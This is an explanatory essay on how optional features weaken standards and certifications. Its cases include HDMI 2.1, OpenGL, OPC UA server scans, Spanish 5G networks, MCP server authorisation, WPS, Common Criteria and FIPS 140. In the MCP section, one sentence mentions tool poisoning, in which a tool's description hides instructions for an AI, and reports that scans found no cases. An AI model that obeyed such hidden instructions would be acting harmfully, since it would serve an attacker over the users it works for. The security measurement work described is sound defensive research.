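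All the headline features of HDMI 2.1 were optional. The company that licenses HDMI also stopped using the 2.0 label for new products, so a socket with only the older capabilities now counted as HDMI 2.1. This became widely known in December 2021 because of a monitor that Xiaomi advertised as HDMI 2.1. According to the small print, it used only the older signalling and showed at most 1080p, a quarter of the pixels of 4K. The licensing company confirmed that the rules allowed this if makers listed the features they supported. Shoppers could no longer rely on the version number and had to check each product's list of features.

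The same organisation handled cables differently. A cable sold as "Ultra High Speed HDMI" must pass tests for the full 48 gigabits per second at an authorised laboratory, and its packaging carries a label that buyers can scan to check. A shopper who sees that label doesn't have to compare features. The cable and the monitor belong to the same generation of the standard, so the difference comes from how each label works.

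OpenGL, a standard for programming 3D graphics, has had hundreds of extensions since 1992, and they helped it develop. A chip maker could add a feature at any time under a name that ended in its own initials, such as NV for Nvidia. The name ended in EXT if several makers agreed on the feature, or ARB if the standard's review board approved it. Programs could ask the graphics driver which extensions it supported. The board could then move a successful feature into the core of a new version of OpenGL, and every driver for that version had to provide it.

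Around 2002, for example, Nvidia and its rival ATI had different extensions for keeping 3D models in the graphics card's fast memory. In February 2003 the board approved a common extension that drew on both, and by July the feature was in the core of OpenGL 1.5. The board could move this quickly, in five months, which is very fast for a standard, because both companies had already built the feature and programmers had already used it.

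Programmers had to write extra code while they waited. The game *Doom 3*, released in 2004, contained separate drawing code for several older Nvidia and ATI chips because the makers' extensions for shading surfaces differed. Some popular extensions never reached the core. One for compressing images became nearly universal on desktop computers but stayed outside the core, and for most of that time the company S3 held patents on the method. In the game-theory model above, S3 had a large private benefit.

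### UCIe 2.0 and the case for options

UCIe is a standard for connecting *chiplets*, small pieces of silicon that a manufacturer combines in one package to make a larger processor. Version 2.0 added many management features, including firmware downloads, power management and error reporting, and critics called the standard too heavy. In a recent Semiconductor Engineering article, *Die-to-die Interconnect Standards In Flux*, the marketing chair of the makers' consortium behind UCIe replied that many of these features are optional and that nobody has to devote silicon to features they won't use.

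That is a reasonable answer for most current buyers. Almost all chiplet projects are internal, so one company designs both sides of every connection. An executive at Synopsys, which sells UCIe designs, estimated that 90% of people therefore don't care about the new features. The rest want them in case a market develops in which companies buy chiplets from one another.

Makers also depart from the mandatory parts. UCIe requires a small circuit that can reverse the order of the wires, in case a designer places a chiplet on a different side. An engineer who co-chairs one of the consortium's working groups said a company can remove this circuit if its chiplets always connect on the same side. He also said Intel changes part of the standard for its own high-volume products. Synopsys sells Compliant, Compatible and Custom versions of its designs, and only the Compliant version fully meets the specification.

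*A standard's integrity can it be safeguarded?* (2005) argues that a compatibility standard loses much of its value when makers adapt, extend or selectively implement it, because nobody can be sure that the products will work together. That doesn't seem to apply to a company that connects only its own chiplets, since it can check them itself, but it would apply if an open market developed. Mismatches between chiplets are especially hard to fix, because engineers can add logic to bridge a mismatch when they combine software-like chip designs, but not when they combine finished silicon.

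A marketing director at Ansys, which makes engineering software, told Semiconductor Engineering that options are manageable if they form a clear hierarchy. If every maker picks its own "smorgasbord", he said, "then it's not a standard". An engineer suggested that the consortium might one day certify chiplets at different levels of compatibility.

### When the core is too rigid

If a standard has no optional parts, everyone must implement all of it, and users may respond by ignoring it or leaving. The World Wide Web Consortium had this problem with XHTML, a stricter form of HTML based on XML, which it recommended to web authors in 2000. XML's rules required a browser to stop and report an error if a page contained even one unclosed tag. Most authors who adopted XHTML sent their pages labelled as ordinary HTML, so browsers did not apply the strict rule to them.

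The consortium then planned a successor, XHTML 2, that was incompatible with existing pages. In 2004 people from Apple, Mozilla and Opera formed their own group to extend HTML instead. The consortium announced in 2009 that it would stop work on XHTML 2, and in 2019 it agreed to leave the HTML standard to the other group.

This is good evidence that makers will abandon a core that burdens them more than it helps them. It is weaker evidence for making parts of a standard optional. Web authors objected to a requirement that few of them needed, and the consortium could have dropped it without making anything optional. The new group wrote detailed rules for how every browser should handle badly written pages, rather than dividing HTML into optional parts. These rules made the core larger but left authors with fewer requirements to meet.

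Divergence can also be worth its drawbacks. Simcoe and Watson point to Unix, an operating system that AT&T created and then largely neglected. A branch from Berkeley had built-in support for internet networking before AT&T's version did. If AT&T had forbidden such changes, users would have had one compatible system without an important feature. But companies later sold their own versions of Unix, and customers found it hard to move programs between them.

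Divergence still causes problems when users leave for a rival standard. Egyedi (2011), in *To Select or Not?*, reviewed what happens when governments buy products built to competing standards, and found that converters between standards make systems more complex and more expensive, and often slower. A rigid core that drives a third of the market to another standard could therefore leave buyers worse off than a looser one with a few well-labelled options. She also noted that findings on the effects of standards wars are scarce and inconclusive, so nobody can say in general when a core becomes too rigid.

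### When options divide a market

Simcoe and Watson caution that their cases are not a representative sample. HDMI and OpenGL aren't representative either, since they are well known partly because one went badly and the other went well. Still, the cases differ in ways that help explain their outcomes.

Options do little harm when a product doesn't have to work with other vendors' products. The online shop's customer-service agent talks to customers in ordinary language, so a customer won't notice that a competitor's agent has a different set of options. If the agent also has to arrange returns with suppliers' agents, any option that one side lacks may stop a return from going through.

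The label also matters, because one name can cover products with very different abilities, as HDMI 2.1 did. OpenGL instead gave each extension its own name, and its version numbers guaranteed everything in the core. Products also need to declare what they leave out. In health records, for example, a receiving system could handle a missing dose more safely if the document stated that the sender never exports doses.

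Profiles help if buyers and makers settle on the same ones, as RISC-V International hopes they will with RVA23. OSI had profiles too, but the US government's profile favoured separate packets while several European profiles favoured connections, so the original disagreement carried over into government purchasing.

Tests need to check whether products work together. Makers of health record systems could pass a validator that examined one document at a time, without anyone checking whether another system could use the document. For QUIC, a newer internet protocol, engineers ran each client against each server and published the results as a grid, which can expose mismatches between products that each pass their own tests. According to Educated Guesswork, when a test fails, the engineers decide which side is wrong, or correct the specification if it is unclear.

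None of this will be enough if the market leader profits from incompatibility. Instant messaging had open protocols by the late 1990s, and AOL's engineers could have connected its service to others without much difficulty, but AOL refused. In 2001 the Federal Communications Commission, the US telecoms regulator, approved AOL's merger with Time Warner on the condition that AOL open its user directory to rivals before offering advanced services such as video. The deals that let people message across networks came only after that.

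## What happens when the safety feature is the optional part?

Shoppers who bought an HDMI 2.1 monitor without the headline features could see the difference on the screen. A missing safety feature is harder to notice, because a product without encryption or a login usually works just as well and may be easier to use. Buyers therefore put little pressure on makers to include safety features, and owners rarely check whether they are turned on.

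### Four states of a protection

A standard can leave a protection in one of four states. Suppose the committee writing the standard for customer-service agents wants a manager to approve every refund over £100.

| State | Who decides whether refunds need approval | What a laboratory can confirm |
|---|---|---|
| Optional to build | The maker, and then the shop | Whether the feature exists |
| Mandatory to build, optional to switch on | The shop, which has to turn it on | That it works when on |
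| On by default | The shop, which has to turn it off | That it works and ships switched on |
| Always on | The committee | That it works and has no off switch |

"Supports refund approval" on a box could describe any of the four. Laboratory tests also can't show how owners configure the product after they buy it. Researchers have to examine running systems to find out, so much of the evidence on optional protections comes from internet scans and recordings of radio traffic.

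### Why protections stall

A protection often keeps costing money after the product ships. Machines that encrypt their connections, for example, need digital certificates that somebody has to install and replace before they expire. The owner gets fewer successful attacks in return, but a salesperson can't demonstrate that. A shop comparing two agents, however, will easily notice that one pays refunds faster because nobody has to approve them.

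Older equipment is another obstacle. A factory that requires encryption loses contact with every machine that doesn't support it. That is 90% of its machines if only 10% support encryption, but just 5% once 95% do. Each owner is therefore better off waiting for others to upgrade first, and if everyone waits, nobody upgrades.

Owners can put off the decision by leaving both the strong and the weak setting available. Products that negotiate their capabilities then use the best setting they share, which may be no protection. The weak setting can also expose products that both support the strong one. In a *downgrade attack*, someone who can alter messages in transit removes the strong settings from the lists that the two products exchange. Unless the protocol detects the change, they then communicate without protection.

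### OPC UA

OPC UA is a protocol that lets industrial machines from different makers exchange readings and commands. Its designers built in security from the start, and Germany's federal cybersecurity office found no systematic errors in the design. Each server offers a list of ways to connect, and the client picks one. The options can include signing messages so that the receiver can detect changes, both signing and encrypting them, or sending them with no protection. The owner separately chooses the cryptographic methods and decides whether users must log in.

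*Easing the Conscience with OPC UA* (Dahlmanns, Lohmöller and colleagues, 2020) measured what owners chose by scanning every address in IPv4, the older and still widespread version of internet addressing, each week from February to August 2020. The final scan found 1,114 servers, excluding directory servers, which only point to other machines.

| Strongest protection on offer | Servers | Share |
|---|---|---|
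| None | 270 | 24% |
| Outdated cryptography only | 280 | 25% |
| Current cryptography, with a weaker alternative | 548 | 49% |
| Current cryptography, with no weaker alternative | 16 | 1% |

Half the servers could make a connection that met current recommendations, but almost all of those also accepted weaker connections. Of the 564 servers with current cryptography, 409 identified themselves with certificates too weak for the methods they advertised.

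The team could also enter 493 of the 1,114 servers (44%) without logging in. They classified 295 of these as production systems and only 42 as tests. Some belonged to parking systems and exposed licence plates and video surveillance data. The researchers changed nothing, but on a third of the open servers a stranger could have overwritten more than a tenth of the values. When all types of fault are counted, 92% of the 1,114 servers fell short of security recommendations.

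That figure stayed between 91% and 94% throughout the seven months. The team also found 385 devices sharing a single certificate, which is like giving 385 houses the same front-door key. They told the manufacturer in April, and it replied that distributors and operators didn't read or understand the manual. In June it sent security information to all its customers, but three months later the researchers could see no difference.

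The scan covers only servers reachable from the internet, and their owners had already skipped one precaution by exposing them. Servers inside closed factory networks may have better settings, or worse ones if their owners rely on the firewall. The figures are also six years old.

Vendors were also at fault. Erba, Müller and Tippenhauer (2021), in *Security Analysis of Vendor Implementations of the OPC UA Protocol*, examined 48 products and software libraries. They checked proprietary products against their manuals and attacked the libraries in a laboratory, for example by presenting an untrusted certificate. They found security problems in 38 of the 48. Seven had no security features, and the other 31 had incomplete features or misleading instructions.

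Some software accepted the unknown certificate and then encrypted its messages so that the attacker could read them, sometimes including a user's password. An owner could follow the manual, choose the strongest mode and still be exposed. Requiring every OPC UA product to include security would have dealt with the seven that had none, but the other 31 needed tests of whether their security worked. Erba and colleagues also faulted the standard for permitting some of the insecure behaviour. The OPC Foundation, which maintains the standard, improved the specification after discussing their findings.

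### 5G in Spain

Operators sometimes turn on protections that a standard leaves optional. Lasierra, Garcia-Aviles and colleagues (2023), in *European 5G Security in the Wild*, recorded the signals between a phone and two operators' 5G networks in six Spanish cities. The 5G standard makes encrypting users' data optional, but the team found encryption everywhere except on one operator's network in Tarragona, where the phone got no 5G data connection.

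*Integrity protection* lets the receiver detect changes made to data on the way, but neither network used it for users' data. Without it, an attacker can tamper with data even when it is encrypted. Both networks also let phones send their permanent identity numbers unencrypted, so someone with the right radio equipment could recognise and track a subscriber.

The main reason was that both operators had attached 5G antennas to their existing 4G core networks. Hiding the permanent identity requires a full 5G core, an arrangement called *standalone* 5G. At the end of 2021, only 22 of more than 176 commercial 5G networks were standalone. Operators could sell a noticeably faster service as 5G without installing the 5G core, which provides much of the new security.

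Two operators in one country are a small sample. Lasierra and colleagues expect similar results elsewhere because the same companies operate in about 70% of EU countries, but they didn't measure those networks. More operators have since launched standalone 5G, which requires phones and base stations to support integrity protection for users' data. That support used to be optional, and the standard still lets operators leave the protection off.

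### Authorisation in the Model Context Protocol

Anthropic introduced the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in November 2024 to connect AI applications to outside tools and data. In *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026), Anthropic reported that the protocol's software development kits (SDKs), packages of ready-made code, were downloaded more than 400 million times a month. The shop from earlier sections might run an MCP *server* with two tools, one to look up an order and one to issue a refund. Its customer-service agent would call them through an MCP *client*. Since July 2026, the client has listed its optional capabilities in every request instead of once at the start of a connection.

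*Authorisation* determines which clients may use the tools, and on whose behalf. MCP's method is based on OAuth, the system behind many "sign in with" buttons. The user logs in with a trusted service, which gives the client a token with limited permissions.

Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), part of the version released on 28 July 2026, makes authorisation optional. A server that offers it over the web SHOULD follow the specification's method, which has many strict rules. For example, a server MUST reject tokens issued for other servers. But a server that issues refunds without checking who is calling can still conform. The March 2025 version (Model Context Protocol, 2025) had the same wording, and the draft of the next version keeps it.

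There are good reasons not to require a login everywhere. Many MCP servers run on the user's own computer and accept no connections from outside, and a public weather service has nothing to protect. The maintainers could still make authorisation mandatory for any server that strangers can reach over a network and whose tools expose private data or change something.

Scans of MCP servers have produced very different percentages, partly because they counted different things. In July 2025 the security company Knostic found more than 1,800 servers on the internet and checked about 120 by hand, all of which showed their list of tools to anyone who asked.

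In a larger study, *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) took 28,715 candidate addresses from search engines for internet-connected devices, sent each an MCP greeting and confirmed 7,973 live servers. Of these, 41% let anyone use their tools without credentials, 29% relied on a fixed key and 30% used OAuth.

In a random sample of the open servers, most were tests or demonstrations, but one was a company's internal customer database, which let any visitor query more than 5,000 records with names, phone numbers and addresses. The 41% includes all unlocked servers, so the share with something worth stealing is probably much smaller.

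A scan in July 2026 found a higher rate, with 92% of 414 tested servers lacking OAuth (*Exposed by Design*, 2026). But that measure also counts servers that use a fixed key, and by the same measure Zhou and colleagues' figure would be 70%. About 42% of the servers confirmed in the July scan disappeared within three days, so many may have been short-lived experiments.

*Same Name, Different Server* (2026) covers a scan of 14,353 servers, including many not offered as remote services. The scan flagged nearly 10% of them for a setting that exposed the server to the network or disabled authentication, and correcting for false alarms lowers that to about 7%. It found no cases of *tool poisoning*, the most discussed attack specific to MCP, in which a tool's description hides instructions for the AI.

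Servers with authorisation also had flaws. Zhou and colleagues tested 119 that used OAuth and found at least one flaw in each, 325 in total. Some could have let an attacker take over a user's account. The team could test only servers that let new clients register automatically, so the results may not hold for the other 2,309 servers with OAuth.

### What MCP's process, tests and tiers require

The July 2026 version turned some advice into rules. According to the Model Context Protocol (2026) announcement, a server may now ask the user for something only while it is handling a request from that user's client, a restriction that earlier versions only recommended. But none of the changes listed in Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) makes authorisation mandatory.

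New protections can also start as extensions. Under Model Context Protocol's *MCP Extensions*, an extension normally goes from experimental to beta, and then either becomes stable or joins the core specification. To enter beta, it needs a formal proposal and a working version in an official SDK. To become stable, it needs a conformance test and two independent implementations, a client and a server, that work together. At every stage, extensions are off unless developers switch them on. Joining the core specification doesn't guarantee that every product will have the feature either, since authorisation is part of the core but optional.

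Since the July release, a proposal that changes the Model Context Protocol's visible behaviour can't become final without a conformance test. The proposal's sponsor must list every MUST and SHOULD and link each to a check or a reason for not testing it. Failing a SHOULD produces only a warning, and a MAY needs no test. The rule isn't retroactive and doesn't require extra security tests. Most importantly for the shop, the suite checks how software behaves when authorisation is in use, so a server whose owner never turns it on can't fail those checks.

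Model Context Protocol's *SDK Tiers* ranks the official SDKs in three nested tiers. Tier 1 requires a 100% pass rate and every non-experimental feature, including optional ones. Tier 2 requires an 80% pass rate, and Tier 3 has no minimum. No tier requires extensions. A developer who uses a Tier 1 SDK in effect has authorisation already built, but somebody still has to switch it on.

According to Model Context Protocol's *SDK Tier Target (SEP-1730)*, an audit in August 2026 put the official SDK for PHP, a programming language for websites, in Tier 3. The SDK passed all 67 server tests but only 10 of the 50 client tests, and 38 of its 40 failures concerned authorisation. Its maintainers publish these failures, but a developer who sees only "Tier 3" can't tell that the client side has almost no working authorisation.

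Tier 2 would rule out a gap that large, because 39 of the 50 client tests cover authorisation. An SDK could still reach 80% while failing ten authorisation tests, since the threshold gives no extra weight to security. Buyers may apply more pressure than the protocol does, for example through AIUC-1, a certification that has controls on tool connections.

### When the optional part is the weakness

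Wi-Fi Protected Setup shows the opposite problem. The Wi-Fi Alliance, the industry group that certifies Wi-Fi products, launched it in 2007 as a separate, optional certification for a convenience feature that let people connect a new device to their home network without typing a long password. They could instead press a button on the router or enter an eight-digit PIN. Routers had to support the PIN method to be certified.

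In December 2011 the researcher Stefan Viehböck published a flaw in how routers checked the PIN. Someone within radio range could find the PIN by repeated guessing, often within hours, and then obtain the network's password, however long it was. Attackers could bypass the network's encryption even though it was sound and its own certificate was still accurate.

Many routers shipped with the feature turned on, so people who had never used it were exposed. The US government's computer emergency team knew of no practical fix and advised owners to turn the feature off, which some routers didn't allow. Makers later limited the number of guesses, but many owners never update their routers.

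The Wi-Fi Alliance had made the PIN, a weak method, mandatory within an optional component. If it had required only the button, a maker could have earned the certificate without including the PIN. Requiring the whole component in every Wi-Fi device would have spread the flaw to more products.

### How long does an option take to become a requirement?

Defenders of optional security can cite Wi-Fi Protected Setup to argue that if a committee makes a protection mandatory too early, every product may inherit its flaws, whereas an option lets engineers find them first. MCP offers some evidence for this. In March 2025 its specification recommended automatic registration of new clients, and Zhou and colleagues later found flaws connected with it in 97% of the servers they tested. The July 2026 version deprecates that method in favour of another, so a strict rule in 2025 would have made every server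 with authorisation build something the maintainers now want to retire.

Some protections have moved from option to requirement, at very different speeds:

| Protection | First available or advised | Required | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| WPA2 encryption in newly certified Wi-Fi products | September 2004 | March 2006 | 1½ years |
| WPA3, its successor | June 2018 | July 2020 | 2 years |
| No shared default passwords on smart devices sold in the UK | October 2018 | April 2024 | 5½ years |
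| Forward secrecy in ordinary TLS connections | January 1999 | August 2018 | 19½ years |

*Forward secrecy* prevents someone who records encrypted traffic today from reading it if they steal the server's long-term key later. It was optional in TLS until version 1.3.

A standard can also require a product to support a safety feature without requiring anyone to use it. A certified Wi-Fi router must support WPA3, but its owner can usually still choose WPA2, and many routers accept both so that older devices can connect. When Wi-Fi expanded into the 6 GHz radio band, the Wi-Fi Alliance required devices to use WPA3 there and did not allow WPA2. This was easy to do because no older devices used the band.

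The Wi-Fi Alliance moved quickly because manufacturers wanted its logo, so it could set a date after which new products without the protection wouldn't get the logo. No organisation had that power over TLS. Large companies can sometimes fill that role. The HTTP/2 standard for web traffic left encryption optional in 2015, but the main browsers supported HTTP/2 only with encryption, so websites that wanted the faster protocol had to encrypt. The makers of the most popular AI applications could likewise block connections to remote MCP servers that lack authorisation, though they would need an exception for harmless public services.

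Standards bodies can also withdraw requirements. From 1998, the standards for IPv6, the newer version of internet addressing, required every device to include IPsec, which can encrypt all its internet traffic. Few owners switched it on, because setting up the keys was difficult and many applications already had their own encryption. In 2011 the Internet Engineering Task Force reduced the requirement to a recommendation.

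Waiting can give maintainers the time and experience to improve a specification, but owners often keep their old settings until something forces a change. OPC UA's maintainers had deprecated two outdated cryptographic methods by 2017. Three years later, 70% of the servers in the scan still accepted at least one of them.

MCP's authorisation has been optional for about 18 months, as long as WPA2 was before it became a requirement. A strict deadline might still be premature, because MCP's maintainers have revised the authorisation rules in every release since March 2025, whereas WPA2 was a finished design. Login services SHOULD now identify themselves in their replies, which helps a client avoid sending a login code to the wrong service. The maintainers expect to change this smaller protection to a MUST in a future version but haven't set a date.

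## What does a certificate for part of a product vouch for?

A certificate supports the listed claims only for a particular version of the product, used with particular settings in a particular environment, and only as far as a check of that depth can show. Buyers can easily forget these limits. Common Criteria, the computer security scheme behind the best-known assurance levels, puts all of these conditions in writing, so it is useful for studying what happens when owners ignore them.

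### The parts of a Common Criteria evaluation

North American and European governments developed Common Criteria in the 1990s to replace separate national schemes. Under Common Criteria, the *target of evaluation* is the exact product, or part of a product, that a laboratory examines. The maker describes it in a *security target*, a document that lists the threats the product should resist, the operating environment it needs and the security functions the maker claims it has. For the online shop's agent, the target of evaluation might be the chat function of version 4.2. The security target might list the threat that a customer tries to read someone else's order, and state the assumption that only the shop's staff can edit the agent's instructions.

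A maker that writes its own security target can choose claims that are easy to meet. To prevent this, experts or large buyers can write a *protection profile*, a standard set of security requirements for one type of product, such as firewalls or operating systems. (RVA23 and similar profiles instead select parts of one standard.) Protection profiles are optional and take a lot of work to write. *On Shapiro's Understanding the Windows EAL4 Evaluation* (Jarvis, 2004) says they hadn't caught on as their designers probably expected.

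The *evaluation assurance level* (EAL), from 1 to 7, measures how thoroughly the laboratory checked the claims. At EAL1, evaluators mostly test whether the functions work as documented. At EAL4 they also study the detailed design and part of the source code, and search for vulnerabilities themselves. At EAL7 the maker must supply mathematical proofs about the design.

A product can be certified at a high level even if its claims are weak. Shapiro's *Understanding the Windows EAL4 Evaluation* gives the example of a customer who needs software that always paints the screen black. A product that paints the screen red could pass at EAL4 and still be useless to that customer. Similarly, a product with modest claims at EAL7 may resist fewer attacks than one with demanding claims at EAL2.

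Member countries have since relied less on the level. Since 2014, countries in the international recognition agreement have had to accept each other's certificates only up to EAL2, unless the evaluation used a protection profile they developed together. The US scheme now evaluates products against approved profiles and no longer awards levels. High levels remain common for the chips in bank cards and passports.

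### Windows 2000

In October 2002 Microsoft's Windows 2000 passed evaluation at EAL4, with an extra requirement on how the company handles reported flaws. It was evaluated against the Controlled Access Protection Profile, a general set of requirements for operating systems. According to the National Information Assurance Partnership's *Validation Report Microsoft Corporation Windows 2000* (2002), the evaluators assumed a "relatively benign environment", in which every user was cleared for the most sensitive information on the system, although users might still try to get around its controls. They also assumed that administrators were trustworthy and competent, that the premises were locked, that network cables were protected, and that every machine on the network was under the same management.

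Shapiro, a computer scientist at Johns Hopkins University, objected mainly to the profile. It was meant for a "non-hostile and well-managed user community" that needed protection from casual attempts to break in, not from determined and well-funded attackers. For ordinary buyers, he said, this meant they shouldn't connect the computer to the internet, run email on it or install software from anyone they didn't trust completely. He conceded that this was the most complete profile available for operating systems at the time, and that commercial versions of Unix were no better.

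Shapiro overstated his other criticism, of the level, when he wrote that an EAL4 evaluation need not examine the software at all. The standard's description, which jim (2002) quoted on a cryptography mailing list that autumn, calls for analysis of "a subset of the implementation". The laboratory also installed Windows in five configurations, ran Microsoft's whole automated test suite on each and added its own tests. Shapiro was also building a rival research system, which he expected to reach EAL7. Microsoft (2002) exaggerated in the other direction when it told customers that the laboratory conducts "rigorous and exhaustive testing at the source-code level".

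The conditions on settings were strict. Microsoft's *Chapter 2. Security Administration*, part of its guide for administrators, lists email, web applications, firewall functions and the issuing of digital certificates as outside the evaluation. Microsoft's *Chapter 3*, on secure configuration, permits 34 background services and requires the owner to disable all others. An administrator had to leave the evaluated configuration to turn a service on or off, because Windows kept no audit record of such changes. The administrator could restore the configuration afterwards.

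Many buyers probably ran a setup that the certificate didn't cover. Windows 2000 servers installed a web server by default, according to Microsoft's *Chapter 1*, the introduction to a more general security guide from 2003. The web server isn't among the 34 permitted services, so a server with the default installation was outside the certificate. Microsoft also warned, in its instructions for new installations, that the web server's basic setup contained many of the most widely exploited vulnerabilities. The general guide describes the certified setup as one that "sacrifice[s] some usability", which gave owners a reason to avoid it.

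Keeping to the certified settings didn't guarantee safety either. CERT (2003), a US centre that publishes security warnings, reported a flaw in Remote Procedure Call, a Windows service that handles requests from other computers. The flaw let an attacker run programs on someone else's machine. Remote Procedure Call was one of the 34 permitted services, so the flaw was probably present in the certified configuration. The Blaster worm began exploiting it in August 2003. The certification assumed a protected network, which would have kept outsiders away but not an infected laptop that an employee carried into the office.

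The Windows 2000 certificate covered only the version with Service Pack 3 and one specific fix, according to Microsoft's *The New Common Criteria Security Evaluation Scheme and the Windows 2000 Evaluation*. Microsoft had released another patch in July, and an owner who installed it was safer but no longer had the certified version.

### Approved mode in FIPS 140

FIPS 140 is the US and Canadian standard for *cryptographic modules*, the hardware or software that encrypts data and holds the keys. US federal agencies that use cryptography to protect sensitive data must use validated modules. Like the Windows certificate, a FIPS 140 certificate often depends on the product's settings, but FIPS 140 explicitly allows uncertified functions in the same product.

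A module can have an *approved mode*, in which it uses only methods that the US government has approved, and another mode that includes unapproved methods. Makers include the unapproved methods because customers need them to read old files or connect to old equipment. The certificate often states that it applies only when the module operates in approved mode, and an accompanying document lists the functions that aren't covered.

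A bank could therefore buy a validated module, use it unmodified to encrypt customer records with an obsolete cipher, and truthfully tell its auditors that the module is validated. Under the current version, FIPS 140-3, the module must give some indication when a service uses an approved method, but the bank's software has to check for it.

The standard also protects the approved functions from the unapproved ones by forbidding the two modes to share secret keys. If they did, an attacker might recover a key by breaking the obsolete cipher and then use it to read everything the module had encrypted with the approved one.

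A certified module can still leave out a part that the buyer's security depends on. In January 2010 the German security company SySS showed how to unlock several encrypted USB drives from SanDisk, Kingston and Verbatim, all of which used validated modules. The encryption was sound, but a program on the user's computer checked the password and, if it was correct, always sent the drive the same unlocking message. An attacker could send that message without knowing the password. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, which runs the validation programme with Canada, replied that the fault seemed to lie in this program and not in the certified module. That was probably right, but an attacker who found a lost drive could still read the medical records on it.

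### When does a claim survive an added feature?

Suppose a certifier has shown that a product's core always has some property. Once the owner adds a feature, the core is sure to keep that property only if the non-interference condition holds.

Computer scientists have a strict version of this condition, which Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer published in 1982. Let w be any sequence of events in the product's life, and let w∖F be the same sequence with every use of feature F removed. The feature does not interfere with the core if, for every possible w,

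core(w) = core(w∖F)

where core(w) is everything the core outputs during w. If this equation holds, the core with the feature never does anything that it couldn't also have done without it. Any claim the certifier proved about the core's output is therefore still true.

The strict condition is sufficient, but most products don't need it. If the agent's payment tool sends the chat function confirmation of a refund, the chat function can pass this on to the customer, so its output depends on the payment tool. This dependence doesn't invalidate a claim such as "the agent always discloses that it is a machine". Engineers usually accept some influence and try to show that it can't invalidate the claims that matter.

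Testing alone can't establish non-interference, because there are too many possible sequences to try. Engineers therefore prefer barriers. If the hardware prevents one program from writing to another's memory, engineers need to check only the barrier and any channels they deliberately left open, rather than every way the program might try to write there.

Even a perfect barrier protects only claims about the core. The core standard forbids the agent from showing one customer's order to another. If the shop adds a code tool that can query the order database, the tool might reveal someone's order without affecting the chat function. The certified claim about chat would still be true, but the shop wanted a promise about the whole agent, and that requires checking the code tool too.

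A feature can also violate an assumption of the evaluation without changing the core. The Windows 2000 evaluators assumed that one organisation managed every machine on the network. An email server that accepts messages from the internet may leave the certified code unchanged, but it brings in files from strangers, whom the assumption excluded.

### Who has to show that parts are separate?

The safety standard for electronics in cars, ISO 26262, puts this burden on the developer. It grades each safety requirement from A to D, with D for the most dangerous failures, and leaves functions without safety requirements to ordinary quality control. Suppose one processor controls the brakes, at level D, and also counts the miles of the current trip, which has no safety role. The developer can either build the trip counter to level D as well, which is expensive, or demonstrate *freedom from interference*,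 meaning that a failure in the counter can't cause the brakes to violate a safety requirement.

The standard suggests which software problems to look for. The trip counter might take up so much processor time that the braking program runs late. It might also overwrite the braking program's memory, or corrupt or delay a message that the program needs. Developers commonly use a watchdog timer to intervene if the braking program misses a deadline, a memory protection unit to block writes outside a program's own area, and numbered messages with checksums to reveal gaps and errors.

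This rule gives the developer a financial reason to do the analysis, because without the analysis the strictest requirements apply to everything on the chip. But freedom from interference doesn't cover every shared failure. If one faulty power supply stops both programs, neither has interfered with the other. ISO 26262 deals with such common causes separately.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) faces a similar problem with products that combine medical and non-medical functions. In 2016 Congress decided that unregulated software shouldn't become regulated just because a company sells it with a regulated function. FDA's *Multiple Function Device Products* defines each distinct purpose of a product as a *function*. The agency reviews only the functions that need approval, but it also assesses whether the others affect the safety or effectiveness of those under review.

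A phone app might warn people with diabetes when their blood sugar is dangerously low and also have a recipe section. The FDA wouldn't review the recipes, but it would want to know whether loading recipe videos could delay a warning, or whether a security hole in the recipe section could let someone alter the readings. According to RAPS's *FDA issues final guidance*, the agency notes that separating the functions can make risks easier to control, especially in cybersecurity, and it may ask for the company's design validation documents. The product's approved uses should not mention the other functions unless they help the reviewed function and the company wants the FDA to consider that benefit.

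The FDA relies heavily on the company's own analysis. In a summary of the draft policy, the law firm Hogan Lovells (2018) wrote that the agency would look at effects on the reviewed function "as determined by the company". A company that overlooks a connection between two functions may therefore never tell the FDA about it. ISO 26262 also depends on the developer's analysis, but a developer who can't show separation has to build everything to the higher level. Both approaches assume that engineers can trace how one part affects another, which is much harder when features share a single AI model.

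### Undetected flaws in certified chips

A buyer who stays within the certificate's scope still depends on the evaluators having found the important flaws. In September 2024, Thomas Roche of NinjaLab, a security research company, published EUCLEAK, an attack on Infineon security chips. The chips are in the YubiKey 5, a small device people plug into a computer to prove who they are when they log in.

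The device proves its identity by signing a message with a secret key, d. For each signature, it picks a fresh random number, k, and computes

s = k⁻¹(h + r·d) mod n

Here h is derived from the message, r is derived from k and forms part of the signature, and n is a fixed public number. An attacker who has the signature knows everything in the equation except k and d, so one who learns k can work out d and clone the device. Infineon's software computed k⁻¹ with a method whose running time depended on the numbers involved. Roche measured the chip's electromagnetic emissions during this step and extracted enough information to recover the key.

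The attack needs physical access and expensive equipment, according to GCVE's *FKIE_CVE-2024-45678* (2024), an entry in a public database of flaws. heise's *Yubikey cloning attack* reported a severity score of 4.9 (medium risk) and noted that the attacker may also need the victim's username, PIN or password. For most people, a YubiKey with this flaw is still much safer than a password alone.

However, the certificates were supposed to cover attackers with that kind of skill and equipment. A reader's comment on Schneier (2024), *YubiKey Side-Channel Attack*, quotes NinjaLab's estimate that the flaw had existed for more than 14 years and that the affected chips and software had passed about 80 Common Criteria evaluations between 2010 and 2024. All of these evaluations included one of the two highest grades of vulnerability analysis, which test resistance to attackers with moderate or high ability.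 One affected smart card from another maker, Feitian, was certified in 2018 at EAL5 with additions, according to Roche in *EUCLEAK*.

Eighty passes are weaker evidence than they seem because the evaluations were clearly not independent. If they had been, and each had even a 5% chance of finding the flaw, the chance of all 80 missing it would have been 0.95⁸⁰, or about 1.7%. But evaluators learn from the same literature on known attacks, and repeating a check adds little if they all overlook the same step. Common Criteria also lets the laboratory reuse results from a certified chip's own evaluation when a maker builds that chip into a new product.

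### Tests that miss faults, and makers who tailor products to the test

Payment-card scanners miss faults that are much easier to detect than EUCLEAK, which took unusual expertise to find. Card companies require businesses that accept cards to follow the PCI DSS security standard, and many online shops must pass regular automated scans by an approved company. Rahaman and colleagues tested six such scanning services, some approved and some not. They presented the work in 2019 and described it in *Security Certification in Payment Card Industry* (2020).

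Researchers built an imitation online shop into which they could insert 35 known security faults, and paid six scanning services to scan it. For each service, they repaired only the faults it required them to fix until it certified the shop, then checked which faults remained. None of the six fully followed the official scanning guidelines, and they certified shops that still had serious faults. The researchers also ran a simpler scan of 1,203 real shopping sites and found that 86% had at least one fault that should have disqualified them.

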